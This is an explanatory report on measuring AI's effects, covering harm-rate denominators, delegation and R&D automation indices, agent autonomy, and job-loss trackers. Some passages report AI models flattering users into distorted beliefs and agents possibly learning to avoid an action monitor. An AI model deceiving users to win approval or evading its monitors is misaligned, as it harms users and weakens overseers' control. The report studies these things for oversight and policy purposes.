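The estimated improvement in the rate depends heavily on OpenAI's own evaluations. The researchers estimated the number of harmful responses by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of undesired responses they inferred from those evaluations. They assumed the same share for every other chatbot. If other companies' chatbots improved less than ChatGPT, the true rate fell by less than estimated.

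### Choosing a denominator

Even with good records, calculating a rate of harm requires choosing what to divide by. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. Santoro, who advised the project behind the six-phase framework, notes that nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes. For deepfakes, the denominator could be the number of files produced, the number of people who see them or the number of situations in which one could do damage.

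Hospitals have better records but face the same difficulty. Santoro identifies three possible denominators for a rate of harm: every output the AI produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which AI is active. If a hospital records ten injuries in a month with 2 million outputs, 100,000 AI-assisted decisions and 20,000 patient encounters, the rate is 5 per million outputs, 1 per 10,000 decisions or 1 per 2,000 encounters. If a software update doubles the number of outputs by adding background ones that no clinician sees, the rate per output halves without making any patient safer. Decisions are a better denominator because they count occasions when AI could affect care, although most electronic health records do not yet flag them.

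Santoro also wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an average can hide a group that fares badly. A rate alone cannot show that AI caused the injuries, so the hospital would need to compare AI-assisted care with similar care given without AI.

### Five tests for an indicator

These difficulties suggest five questions to ask of any proposed indicator:

- *Would it read differently in a world of heavy use without harm?* Analysts can imagine that everyone uses AI constantly and is better off, then ask what the indicator would show. The share of code that people review fails this test, because it would also fall if automated reviewers had made human review unnecessary.
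- *Does it have a denominator?* The denominator should count people at risk or real opportunities for harm, and a company should not be able to inflate it with a software update.
- *Does it measure an outcome apart from AI use?* Hours spent with a chatbot and the number of delegated decisions are measures of use. So is a "dependence score" based on how often people consult AI. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is an outcome.
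- *Does it differ between heavy and light users?* If using AI causes the harm, heavier users should usually show more of it. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with AI agents and success at fixing hidden defects, though 36 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Earlier differences between the groups and ambient exposure can also distort the comparison. The same cautions apply to comparisons of occupations by occupational exposure score.
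- *Did it move before AI arrived?* If exam pass rates had already been falling by two points a year for a decade, another two-point fall would be no evidence against AI. A fall of five points would be worth investigating.

Even if an indicator passes all five tests, something else that changed when AI arrived may have caused the harm it measures. Indicators that fail may still be useful for other purposes. Adoption measures, for example, can supply the denominator for a rate of harm.

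Suppose two insurance offices each handle 80% of claims with the same AI tool and get 95% of those claims right. At Office A, every clerk handles a fifth of their claims without the tool. At Office B, a fifth of the clerks handle all the unassisted claims, and the others always use the tool. Because both figures are the same at the two offices, they can't reveal a difference in the clerks' unaided skill.

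Testing clerks with the tool switched off reveals a drop in accuracy at Office B. Before the tool arrived, clerks at both offices got 90% of a standard set of claims right. Two years later, Office A's clerks still score 90%. At Office B, clerks who work without the tool also score 90%, but those who use it score 65%, and the office average has fallen to 70%. These scores have a denominator, measure an outcome separate from AI use, and differ between heavy and light users. If both groups at Office B scored close to the office average on the earlier test, they did not start out this far apart.

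Whether the loss matters depends on how often clerks have to work without the tool. If the tool failed for a full day when each office received 1,000 claims, split equally among all its clerks, Office A would get about 100 wrong and Office B about 300.

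## Measuring use and delegation

A manager at Office B would need to know what share of each clerk's claims AI handled to decide whom to test, even though that figure could not reveal the lost skill. Measures of use and delegation show how many people are at risk and where people have stopped doing a task themselves. Delegation means handing over a task or decision. Someone who only asks for advice and then does the work keeps at least some of the practice.

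### How to build a delegation index

AI companies hold records of what people ask their systems to do, and a delegation index reduces samples of those records to a few percentages. The main public example is the Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published since February 2025. The work has five steps:

1. *Draw a sample of conversations.* For its March edition, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from 5 to 12 February. A single week can be unusual, and for its June edition Anthropic (2026) began sampling a slice of conversations every day.
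2. *Match each conversation to a task.* Anthropic uses O*NET, a US government catalogue of occupations and the tasks they involve.
3. *Classify how much the user hands over.* A conversation counts as *automation* if Claude does the task directly, with the user giving an instruction and perhaps passing back error messages. It counts as *augmentation* if the user works through the task with Claude, asks to learn something, or wants a check on their own work. Claude does the classifying. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) had it answer set questions about anonymised transcripts.
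4. *Add up the labels.* This gives the share of use in each category, for all tasks together or for one occupation or country.
5. *Repeat with the same definitions.* If the sample, the questions or the classifying model changes, analysts need to score some conversations both ways to see how much of any movement comes from the change.

In the first edition, augmentation accounted for 57% of use and automation for 43%, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). In August 2025 automation was slightly ahead, at 49% to 47%. By November 2025 augmentation led again on the Claude.ai chat service, by 52% to 45%, according to figures Anthropic published in January 2026. These readings don't show a steady move towards delegation. Anthropic also changed its product during this period, and a new feature can change how much back-and-forth a task takes without changing how much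 people rely on Claude.

Businesses delegate much more. Claims Journal's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that 77% of companies' use involved automation patterns, based on requests that firms' own software sent to Claude through a programming interface. Some of this difference comes from the channel, since software is seldom used for back-and-forth conversation with Claude. The difference also makes an average over both channels hard to interpret. If automation stayed at 45% in chat and 77% through the interface, and the interface's share of all use rose from 30% to 60%, the combined figure would climb from about 55% to 64% with no change in how anyone worked.

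The labels are also an imperfect guide to who exercised judgment. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Axios that the distinction between delegating a task and "batting the ball back and forth" was subtle. Suppose one lawyer asks Claude for a complete contract clause and then rewrites most of it in a word processor. Another discusses a clause with Claude for an hour and accepts every suggestion. The first conversation looks like automation, because the transcript doesn't include the lawyer's later edits, and the second looks like augmentation, even though the second lawyer gave up more of the decision.

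In the June edition, Anthropic added a survey and linked the answers to each respondent's use of Claude. Respondents whose use was most automated expected AI to take on more of their tasks within a year, but they were also the most optimistic about their pay, job security and sense of meaning at work. That counts a little against treating automation as a sign of harm. But the survey reached only people who were still using Claude, so it may have missed people who had lost their jobs to automation. Respondents also said that AI could do more of their work than Anthropic's exposure score for their occupation implied, so the company's records probably understate what people could hand over to AI.

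### AI's share of AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic applied the same kind of measurement to itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Wheatley (2026) explains one reason for tracking this in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*: people who let AI build new models may fail to understand how dangerous those models are.

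The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its main levels:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI has no part in the task |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI can do large portions of the task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
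| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do about it, then develops, tests and deploys the solution with no human involvement |

Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March, so nearly all of the rise would have come within five months. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

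Anthropic produced these figures by having its own models rate internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model might give AI too much credit. The records might also skew its ratings, for example if agents write long accounts of their work while their supervisors make the important decisions in unrecorded conversations.

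The index was under 1% in February, which would be very unlikely if the raters had wrongly placed even 5% of ordinary work at AL4. False positives are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 26%, provided that Anthropic used the same rater and similar records for both months. The false positive rate could still have risen if agents wrote a larger share of the records by August. A stronger check would be to have the people who supervised a random sample of tasks rate them without seeing the model's rating.

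A figure such as "26% of the work" is harder to interpret when AI changes which work gets done. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised this objection to any measure of the fraction of work done by AI. For example, a team might complete 100 research tasks a month, all led by people, and then let AI run 35 small experiments that nobody would previously have bothered with. AI would then lead 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, although people would still lead everything they led before. The index would also be 26% if people had instead handed over 26 of their original 100 tasks, but they would lose much more practice. Reporting the number of human-led tasks alongside the percentage would distinguish the two cases.

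Some outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 staff. According to long extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and staff said that this came mainly from assistance and less from fully autonomous contributions. This fits an index with a lot of work at AL3 and none at AL5, but METR was estimating speed, and its result could hold whether Claude led 10% of the work or 40%.

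### How long agents run alone

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as editing files and running tests, to reach a goal. In principle, the longer it works without a person stepping in, the more that person has delegated.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from the start of each turn until it stopped. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. However, experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

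Someone who tracked approvals but not interruptions would conclude that experienced users had stopped supervising, when many may have moved from approving every step to watching and intervening. Duration is also a poor measure of how much work people hand over, because a faster model can finish the same job in less time. Dividing the time a skilled person would have needed by the number of human interventions would be more informative, but it requires estimating that time.

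Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards. Each week, it flagged roughly 100,000 for more automated review and escalated about 50 to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies that the second system escalated about one in every one to two million to people.

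These numbers show how thinly human attention is spread, but not whether it is enough. The share of decisions blocked would fall if agents behaved better or if they learned to avoid the monitor. It would also fall, with no change in behaviour, if agents split each task among more sub-agents, because the total number of decisions would grow. Planted violations, like the planted errors for human reviewers, would show what share of violations the monitor catches.

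### Counting the firms that use AI

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used in producing goods or services. The Bureau then widened it to AI used in any business function, such as marketing or accounting. Before the change, the share of firms answering yes grew from under 4% in late 2023 to about 10% by the autumn of 2025. Under the new wording, it was about 18% by the end of that year.

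Much of that jump came from the change in the question's wording. An analyst who joined the two series would report that adoption had almost doubled within weeks, which would falsely trigger any alarm based on growth. The usual remedy is to ask each version to a random half of the sample for a while. If 10% said yes to the old wording and 17% to the new in the same weeks, analysts could multiply the earlier figures by 1.7, although the ratio might differ between industries.

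Even when its wording stays the same, the survey measures only whether firms use AI. A bakery whose owner asked a chatbot for one slogan counts the same as an insurer that lets AI settle most claims. The survey's advantage over usage records is that it includes firms that use no AI, so it can show what share of firms do, and it counts the use of any company's AI.

Anthropic also publishes an AI Usage Index, which compares a country's share of Claude.ai use with its share of the working-age population. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore's use was 4.6 times what its population would predict and India's was 0.27 times. A low value could mean that people use little AI or that they prefer another company's chatbot, and the index doesn't measure whether people are better off.

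### Conversations that could distort judgment

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the study of Claude conversations that appeared in earlier examples, comes closer to measuring a harm. The researchers analysed about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated each one for its potential to disempower the user, on a scale from none to severe, and the researchers checked the ratings against human labels. They looked for three kinds of distortion:

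| Potential for | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's unfounded theory that others are persecuting them | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | Claude pronounces on whether a user's partner is a bad person | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | Claude writes a personal message that the user sends word for word | About 1 in 6,000 |

Mild potential was much more common, appearing in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. The study also rated circumstances that could make distortion more likely, such as a user being in crisis or treating Claude as an authority. Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations.

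The study's evidence of a rise between late 2024 and late 2025 comes only from conversations that users chose to rate, so the rise could reflect changes in Claude, its users or who gave feedback. Users tended to rate conversations with moderate or severe potential favourably, so a company that trains its models to earn approval may be encouraging some of these conversations.

The word "potential" matters because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do. A person might ask Claude to write an apology, send it unchanged and be glad of it for years. Another might read a confident confirmation of a false theory and dismiss it. Messages of regret are an exception, but people who never notice the harm or never return don't send them. A transcript also can't show what would have happened without Claude, such as whether a friend would have given the same bad advice.

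Rates per conversation are also hard to turn into rates per person. If severe belief distortion struck at random in 1 of every 1,300 conversations, someone who had three conversations a day would have about a 57% chance of at least one such conversation in a year. If most cases instead involve a small group of users who return to the same subject, nearly everyone else would have none, while that group could be seriously harmed. Counting affected users as well as conversations would greatly help a health agency find out which is true.

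### The adoption tests applied

Most of these measures fail the first of the five tests for an indicator:

| Measure | Different if heavy use were harmless? | Denominator | Outcome apart from AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, automation share | No | Conversations with Claude | No |
| R&D Automation Index | No | Research and development at one company | No |
| Length of unattended runs | No | Agent turns | No |
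| Census survey | No | US firms | No |
| Potential for distortion | Probably | Claude.ai conversations | Partly, since it measures a risk and seldom its result |

The other two tests are harder to apply. There is no data on the share of chatbot conversations from before chatbots existed, so analysts can't look for an earlier trend. They can compare heavy and light users, but only by linking use to other data about the same people. The June survey linked use to attitudes. Linking it to test scores or earnings would be more useful for detecting harm, but few people outside the AI companies could currently attempt it.

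### Who can see the records

Each provider has records only of its own customers, so a student who drafts essays with one chatbot and checks them with another looks like a light user to both companies. Platform records also leave out everyone who doesn't use the product, so Parikh and colleagues used a representative US survey, which found that 57% of adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Daily use was 20–21% among the college-educated and 8% among those without college education. But people who answer surveys forget what they did and often don't know that a product contains AI. Social Europe, reporting on a workshop in Brussels, argues that only AI providers can gather reliable data on actual use and that researchers need access to it to check what people and firms report about themselves.

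The most valuable comparison, between delegation and loss of skill, is difficult to make while protecting privacy. To learn whether nurses who delegate more triage decisions lose skill faster, researchers would need to match each nurse's usage records to their drill scores, which they can't do if names are removed from the records. A panel of volunteers could agree to the matching, with the provider returning only group totals, but nurses who agree to such monitoring may be more careful than the rest.

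Privacy also conflicts with keeping the index consistent. When a company replaces its classifying model, it would naturally check the new one by scoring last year's conversations again, but it can't if it has deleted them to protect its users. It could keep a fixed set of conversations from users who have consented, and run every new classifier on that set.

Proposals for wider access differ in who would see which data. In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) called for requiring AI companies, itself included, and other firms to report how they deploy AI and how it affects their workforces. It conceded that data from a single company is incomplete. The proposal in Social Europe would require providers to give researchers access to usage data, much like the EU's Digital Services Act but with continuous access. Under that act, regulators vet researchers who want data from very large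 online platforms. A platform can ask for changes to a request that threatens its security or trade secrets, but it must suggest another way to meet the researchers' need.

Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators would check the figures Anthropic publishes, including the R&D measures.

METR's investigation of Anthropic shows that voluntary access can give an evaluator more evidence than it can publish. thezvi notes that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing data and internal surveys, and submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic used its right to redact the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material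 had been redacted and which kinds of conclusion depended on it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

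That is a serious objection to publishing research methods, but a much weaker one to publishing the share of legal or nursing tasks that people delegate, which would hardly help a rival train a better model. Usage figures could reveal which industries a company is winning, but regulators could address that by delaying publication or combining several companies' data.

A more practical objection to reporting duties is that companies' figures might not be comparable. Without a standard method, two companies could publish different delegation rates for identical use because their classifiers define delegation differently. A company might also choose the classifier that gives the more flattering rate. Regulators could require every company to run its classifier on a shared set of conversations that people had already labelled. If one classifier marked 40% of the set as automation and another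 marked 55%, readers would know that a similar gap between the companies' published rates might come from the classifiers alone.

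## Measuring effects on jobs

Delegation figures can't show whether anyone has lost work, but governments and payroll companies already record who is hired, who leaves and who claims unemployment benefits. Those records rarely mention AI, so researchers combine them with an occupational exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already doing. They then check whether employment has changed differently in high-scoring occupations than in low-scoring ones, so the result depends on the score as well as the employment records.

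### How the California tracker works

California launched a public tracker of this kind in June 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had called for it in an executive order a month earlier, according to CBS News' *California launches tool to track whether AI is costing workers jobs*. The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, built it with the state agency that handles unemployment insurance. People who file a claim pick their last occupation from a menu, and the tracker attaches two occupational exposure scores to it, according to *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026).

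The *potential score* estimates what AI could do. It comes from a 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated more than 19,000 pairs of tasks and occupations. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could cut the time it takes by at least half, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance. In their technical appendix, Hyman and colleagues give the simplified example of a casino cashier with three equally important tasks that score 1, 0.5 and 0, which gives the occupation a score of 0.5.

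The *observed score* uses records of Claude use from December 2024 and January 2025. It takes each task's share of all Claude use, divides that share equally among the occupations that include the task, and adds up the results for each occupation. The two scores can rank occupations differently. In the same simplified example, online merchants score higher than casino cashiers on potential (1 against 0.5) but lower on observed use (0.45 against 0.55).

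Across real occupations, the two scores have a correlation of 0.55, and some of the differences are very large:

| Occupation | Potential score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 95.0% | 6.16% |
| Proofreaders | 97.5% | 0.04% |
| Telephone operators | 89.5% | 0.00% |

The observed score is a share of one company's total use, so a small occupation scores low even if its members use Claude all day. Proofreaders' low score therefore doesn't mean that they avoid AI. If everyone used Claude twice as much for every task, no occupation's score would change.

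Joining the scores to the claims loses some detail, because the claims use an older and broader list of occupations. Where one category on that list covers several modern occupations, the researchers average their scores, weighted by how many Californians worked in each in 2021. The category "computing and account-recording occupations" includes bookkeeping clerks, who score 0.80 on potential, stock clerks, who score 0.18, and sports umpires, who score 0.31. The category's average is 0.53, and the tracker counts scores of 0.49 or more as high, so a stock clerk who files a claim under this category is counted as highly exposed to AI. Such errors tend to blur the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring jobs, which makes a real effect harder to see.

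### Two scores, two counts

The latest readings come from California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026). Each is a three-month average of monthly claims from high-scoring occupations, compared with the average a month earlier:

| Update | Potential score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 52,300 to 52,800 (+1.0%) | 70,300 to 72,500 (+3.1%) |
| August 2026 | 52,800 to 52,200 (−1.2%) | 72,500 to 71,800 (−1.0%) |
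| September 2026 | 52,200 to 49,900 (−4.4%) | 71,800 to 65,300 (−9.1%) |
| October 2026, seasonally adjusted | 50,500 to 49,800 (−1.3%) | 65,800 to 64,500 (−2.0%) |

In the September update, the observed score gave a count 31% higher than the potential score and a fall about twice as steep. Both drew on the same claims, but the results differed because different jobs were above the line on each score. Education, for example, ranks second among industries for its share of high-scoring claims on the observed score but tenth on the potential score. School staff often claim benefits over the summer, so the school calendar might explain part of the steeper fall. Reports of "AI-exposed" job losses therefore need to state which score they used.

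Seasonal adjustment can reverse the apparent trend in claims. The September update reported that seasonally adjusted claims had risen slightly, but the unadjusted averages it printed had fallen. The October update switched to adjusted averages, so its starting figures don't match the September results.

The averaging also hides sudden changes. When a three-month average falls by 6,500, the newest month has about 19,500 fewer claims than the month it replaced, unless the state has revised older figures. A sharp rise in layoffs would show up at only a third of its size in the first month.

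Researchers must also choose whether to update the score as AI use changes. In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory, two researchers at Anthropic, published a measure designed to combine what AI could do with what people use it for. According to Hyman and colleagues, the measure adds data from business customers and accounts for how much of an occupation's potential exposure people have realised in practice. Suppose AI could do eight of an occupation's ten tasks, but people use it for only two. A score based on potential use would already be high, while one based on realised use would start low and rise as workers handed over more tasks. The score based on realised use is therefore more useful as an early warning of where to look.

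But if updating the score changes the list of high-scoring occupations every few months, claims from those occupations can rise simply because a large occupation joined the list. One solution is to publish two series, one with the list fixed at a starting date and one with the current list. When Hyman and colleagues reran the statewide analysis with the new measure, they still found no break in the trend.

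### What the claims showed

Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in claims from high-scoring occupations through May 2026. Occupations with high potential scores accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025, and they found no statistically significant increase since before the pandemic. They note that this agrees with the Yale Budget Lab, which found no significant trend in the occupational exposure scores of unemployed people in a national household survey. Social Europe singles out Yale's monthly tracker for effectively combining such scores with actual labour-market developments, although the tracker covers only the United States.

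Claims from high-scoring occupations did rise in some groups. Among people with a bachelor's degree, monthly claims from these occupations rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still at about 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from high-scoring occupations rose by over 50% and stayed high relative to the rest of the state. Technology-heavy industries also had a large increase.

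The early part of these increases probably had little to do with AI. Technology companies were cutting back after hiring rapidly during the pandemic, and interest rates had gone up. In the Bay Area, the average observed score of people claiming benefits began to rise several months before ChatGPT was released. The cutbacks don't explain as well why claims remain high three years later, but the tracker has no information on which employers adopted AI.

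Some patterns may also be due to chance. The tracker divides claims by age, gender, education, industry, ethnicity and 14 regions, and gives each group two scores, so a few groups will probably look unusual in any year. This is less of a concern for the Bay Area and the technology industry, because anyone would have looked there first.

To test whether the tracker could detect AI layoffs, Hyman and colleagues picked six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" job cuts. Claims from those employers had been about 100 a week, then jumped in the week of the layoffs, with a disproportionate number from high-scoring occupations. The researchers estimate that 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks. This is good evidence that the tracker is sensitive to large layoffs, but little evidence that it is specific to those caused by AI. A company that fired its programmers because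 it had lost a big customer would produce the same jump in the same occupations.

The tracker covers young people least well. Many have not worked long enough to qualify for benefits, and others don't know that they can claim. Its charts leave out claimants aged 25 and under because there are too few to give a stable line.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Payroll records do cover those workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses anonymised records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together have over 26 million US employees. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by potential score and tracks employment by age within each group.

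Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two highest-scoring groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The 19% gap that the study reports is the shortfall relative to keeping pace:

*1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19*

Employment in high-scoring occupations grew by about 10% among workers aged 35 to 49. This is evidence against a general decline in those occupations, which should have reduced employment at every age.

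National totals would barely show this. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and their total employment fell by only 2% because growth in low-scoring jobs offset most of their losses elsewhere. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the highest-scoring group.

The gap has widened to 19%, from 15% in the data for July 2025. Earlier versions of the study led with 13% and then 16%, but those figures aren't directly comparable with the 19% because they came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. After the researchers improved their data processing, the model's results became more sensitive to the choices they made, and they now emphasise the simpler comparison.

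Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the automation and augmentation labels from the Anthropic Economic Index. Among the youngest workers, employment fell most in occupations where Claude use was mostly automation, and the association weakened steadily with age. Occupations with more augmentation showed no similar decline. An automation share only measures adoption, but here it helped predict where employment fell. Base pay differed little between high-scoring and low-scoring jobs, so an indicator that tracked only salaries would have missed the decline in employment.

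The researchers describe their results as early signs and not as estimates of what AI caused. To test other explanations, they compared the highest-scoring fifth of occupations with the lowest-scoring fifth, among firms with records since 2018, and adjusted for other features of each occupation:

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
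| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 points |
| Remote work offered in job adverts | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| Interest rates, adverts and degrees together | −8.0 points |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, but adjusting for education halves it, and after all three adjustments the remaining gap could be due to chance. The interpretation depends on why education matters. If AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, education is part of how AI affects jobs, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect being measured. If graduates' prospects worsened for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjustment removes a distortion. These explanations are hard to separate with the data because no occupation in the lowest-scoring fifth has more than 35% graduates,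 which leaves few similar jobs to compare. However, young workers' employment also diverged by score in occupations with few graduates, so a weak job market for graduates can't be the whole explanation.

The trend before ChatGPT is a second problem. High-scoring occupations gained 13 points on low-scoring ones early in the pandemic, by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, which had occurred by late 2022, may only have reversed the pandemic boom. Such a reversal is less likely to explain the remaining 17.

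### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that it is too early to blame AI because the jobs with high occupational exposure scores are often the ones that people can do from home. The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame* (2026) explains why remote work could hurt beginners in particular. They need more supervision than experienced staff and learn by watching senior colleagues, and both are harder at a distance.

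The study covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. In separate models, a large increase (two standard deviations) in either AI exposure or remote work predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler put both into the same model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also favours remote work as the explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring started in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

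Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, and the gap shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. When they replicated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the ADP data, AI exposure still predicted a lower junior share of new hires. They suspect the studies disagree because their data differ. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts and defined "junior" by the seniority of the role, whereas the ADP analysis used age. A 40-year-old trainee would therefore count as junior only under Lambert and Schindler's definition.

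Among jobs that people can't do from home, young workers' employment also grew more slowly where occupational exposure scores were higher. Some of these jobs, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist, have fairly high scores. This is the strongest evidence against remote work as the only cause. But remote work and AI may not be separate causes, because a firm that has written down its procedures so that staff can work from home has also made the work easier to hand to AI.

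A drop in openings for beginners is a loss whatever the cause, and an indicator can measure it reliably even while the cause is disputed. But a government that wants to fix the problem needs to know the cause, because subsidising office-based apprenticeships would make more sense if remote work were responsible than if AI were.

### How studies of hiring and layoffs can both be right

The payroll study found fewer young people in high-scoring jobs, while California found no surge in claims from such jobs. These results are compatible because employment can fall without anyone losing a job. If an office normally replaces the 30 people who leave each year and now replaces only 20, it has 10 fewer workers but hasn't laid anyone off. The 10 people it would have hired have no layoff to report, and many don't qualify for benefits.

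This is what Brynjolfsson and colleagues observed. Hiring of young workers fell more in high-scoring occupations, and *separations*, meaning all departures for any reason, fell as well. That seems to contradict the increase in claims among California's graduates, but separations include people who resign. This invented group of workers shows how all the findings could hold at once:

| | Before | After |
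|---|---|---|
| Hired | 240 | 170 |
| Resigned | 200 | 140 |
| Laid off | 40 | 60 |
| Total separations | 240 | 200 |
| Change in employment | 0 | −30 |

Layoffs rise by half, which a tracker of unemployment claims would detect. Total separations still fall because people are afraid to resign when few firms are hiring. Employment drops because hiring has fallen further than separations. An analyst who saw only one row of the table would be misled about the others.

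The unemployment rate might not reflect the same change if would-be beginners stay in education or take jobs in shops and warehouses. In that case, the change would not trigger recession indicators based on that rate, such as the Sahm rule, or any policy tied to it.

### Why asking employers fails

Employers in New York must notify the state before a major layoff or plant closure, and since 2025 the state has used the notice form to ask whether AI was among the reasons. The Straits Times' *California launches AI job loss tracker as layoff fears grow* reported in June 2026 that more than 160 companies had filed notices in the year after the change, and none had named AI. Connecticut passed a similar measure in May 2026.

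Labour experts told the newspaper that the data are probably incomplete because employers report on themselves. If every company had answered honestly, the result would nearly rule out AI as a common cause of mass layoffs, because the chance of no company naming AI would be about 1 in 3,700 even if it had played a part in just 5% of the layoffs. But an employer gains nothing by saying yes on a public form, and could attract bad publicity or a dispute with its staff. What employers say about AI depends heavily on the audience. The six employers in the California test show that incentives can also work the other way, since a company may like to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient.

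Even an honest employer may not know whether AI caused its layoffs. Suppose a firm gives its customer service staff an AI tool, finds a year later that it needs fewer people, and cuts 50 jobs when sales fall. The manager who completes the form could truthfully give "lower sales" as the reason. Also, only firms that lay off many people at once receive the form, so it misses a firm that just stops hiring graduates.

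An indicator that always reads zero could mean either that AI is causing no layoffs or that employers aren't reporting them. New York could learn more by auditing a random sample of layoff notices, asking the workers which tasks AI had taken over and checking what software the firm had bought. Comparing the share of audited layoffs that involved AI with the share that employers declared would show how many go unreported on the form.

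### What labour surveys can't see

Official surveys avoid some of the problems of payroll data. ADP's payroll sample has too many large firms and too few shops and restaurants, and a person who moves from a large company to a start-up may disappear from it. But surveys measure small groups poorly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis with the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, and found mostly noise because it includes so few young people in each occupation.

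The American Community Survey is much larger but annual. Between 2022 and 2024, it showed a gap of 2.2 points in young workers' employment growth between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring fifths of occupations, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The survey's margin of error was about 3.3 points either way, so its gap could easily be zero. The two sources gave very similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both showed a gap of more than 20 points. Their results differed for education, health and public administration, where the survey showed young people's employment growing 24.5 points faster in high-scoring jobs, while ADP showed a small gap in the other direction.

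Part of the disagreement may come from the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which altered the weights that turn survey answers into national totals. It advises users to compare percentages instead of totals where they can, but the Canaries measure is a change in totals. Using unweighted counts of respondents roughly doubles the survey's gap, to 4.7 points, which is still far below ADP's.

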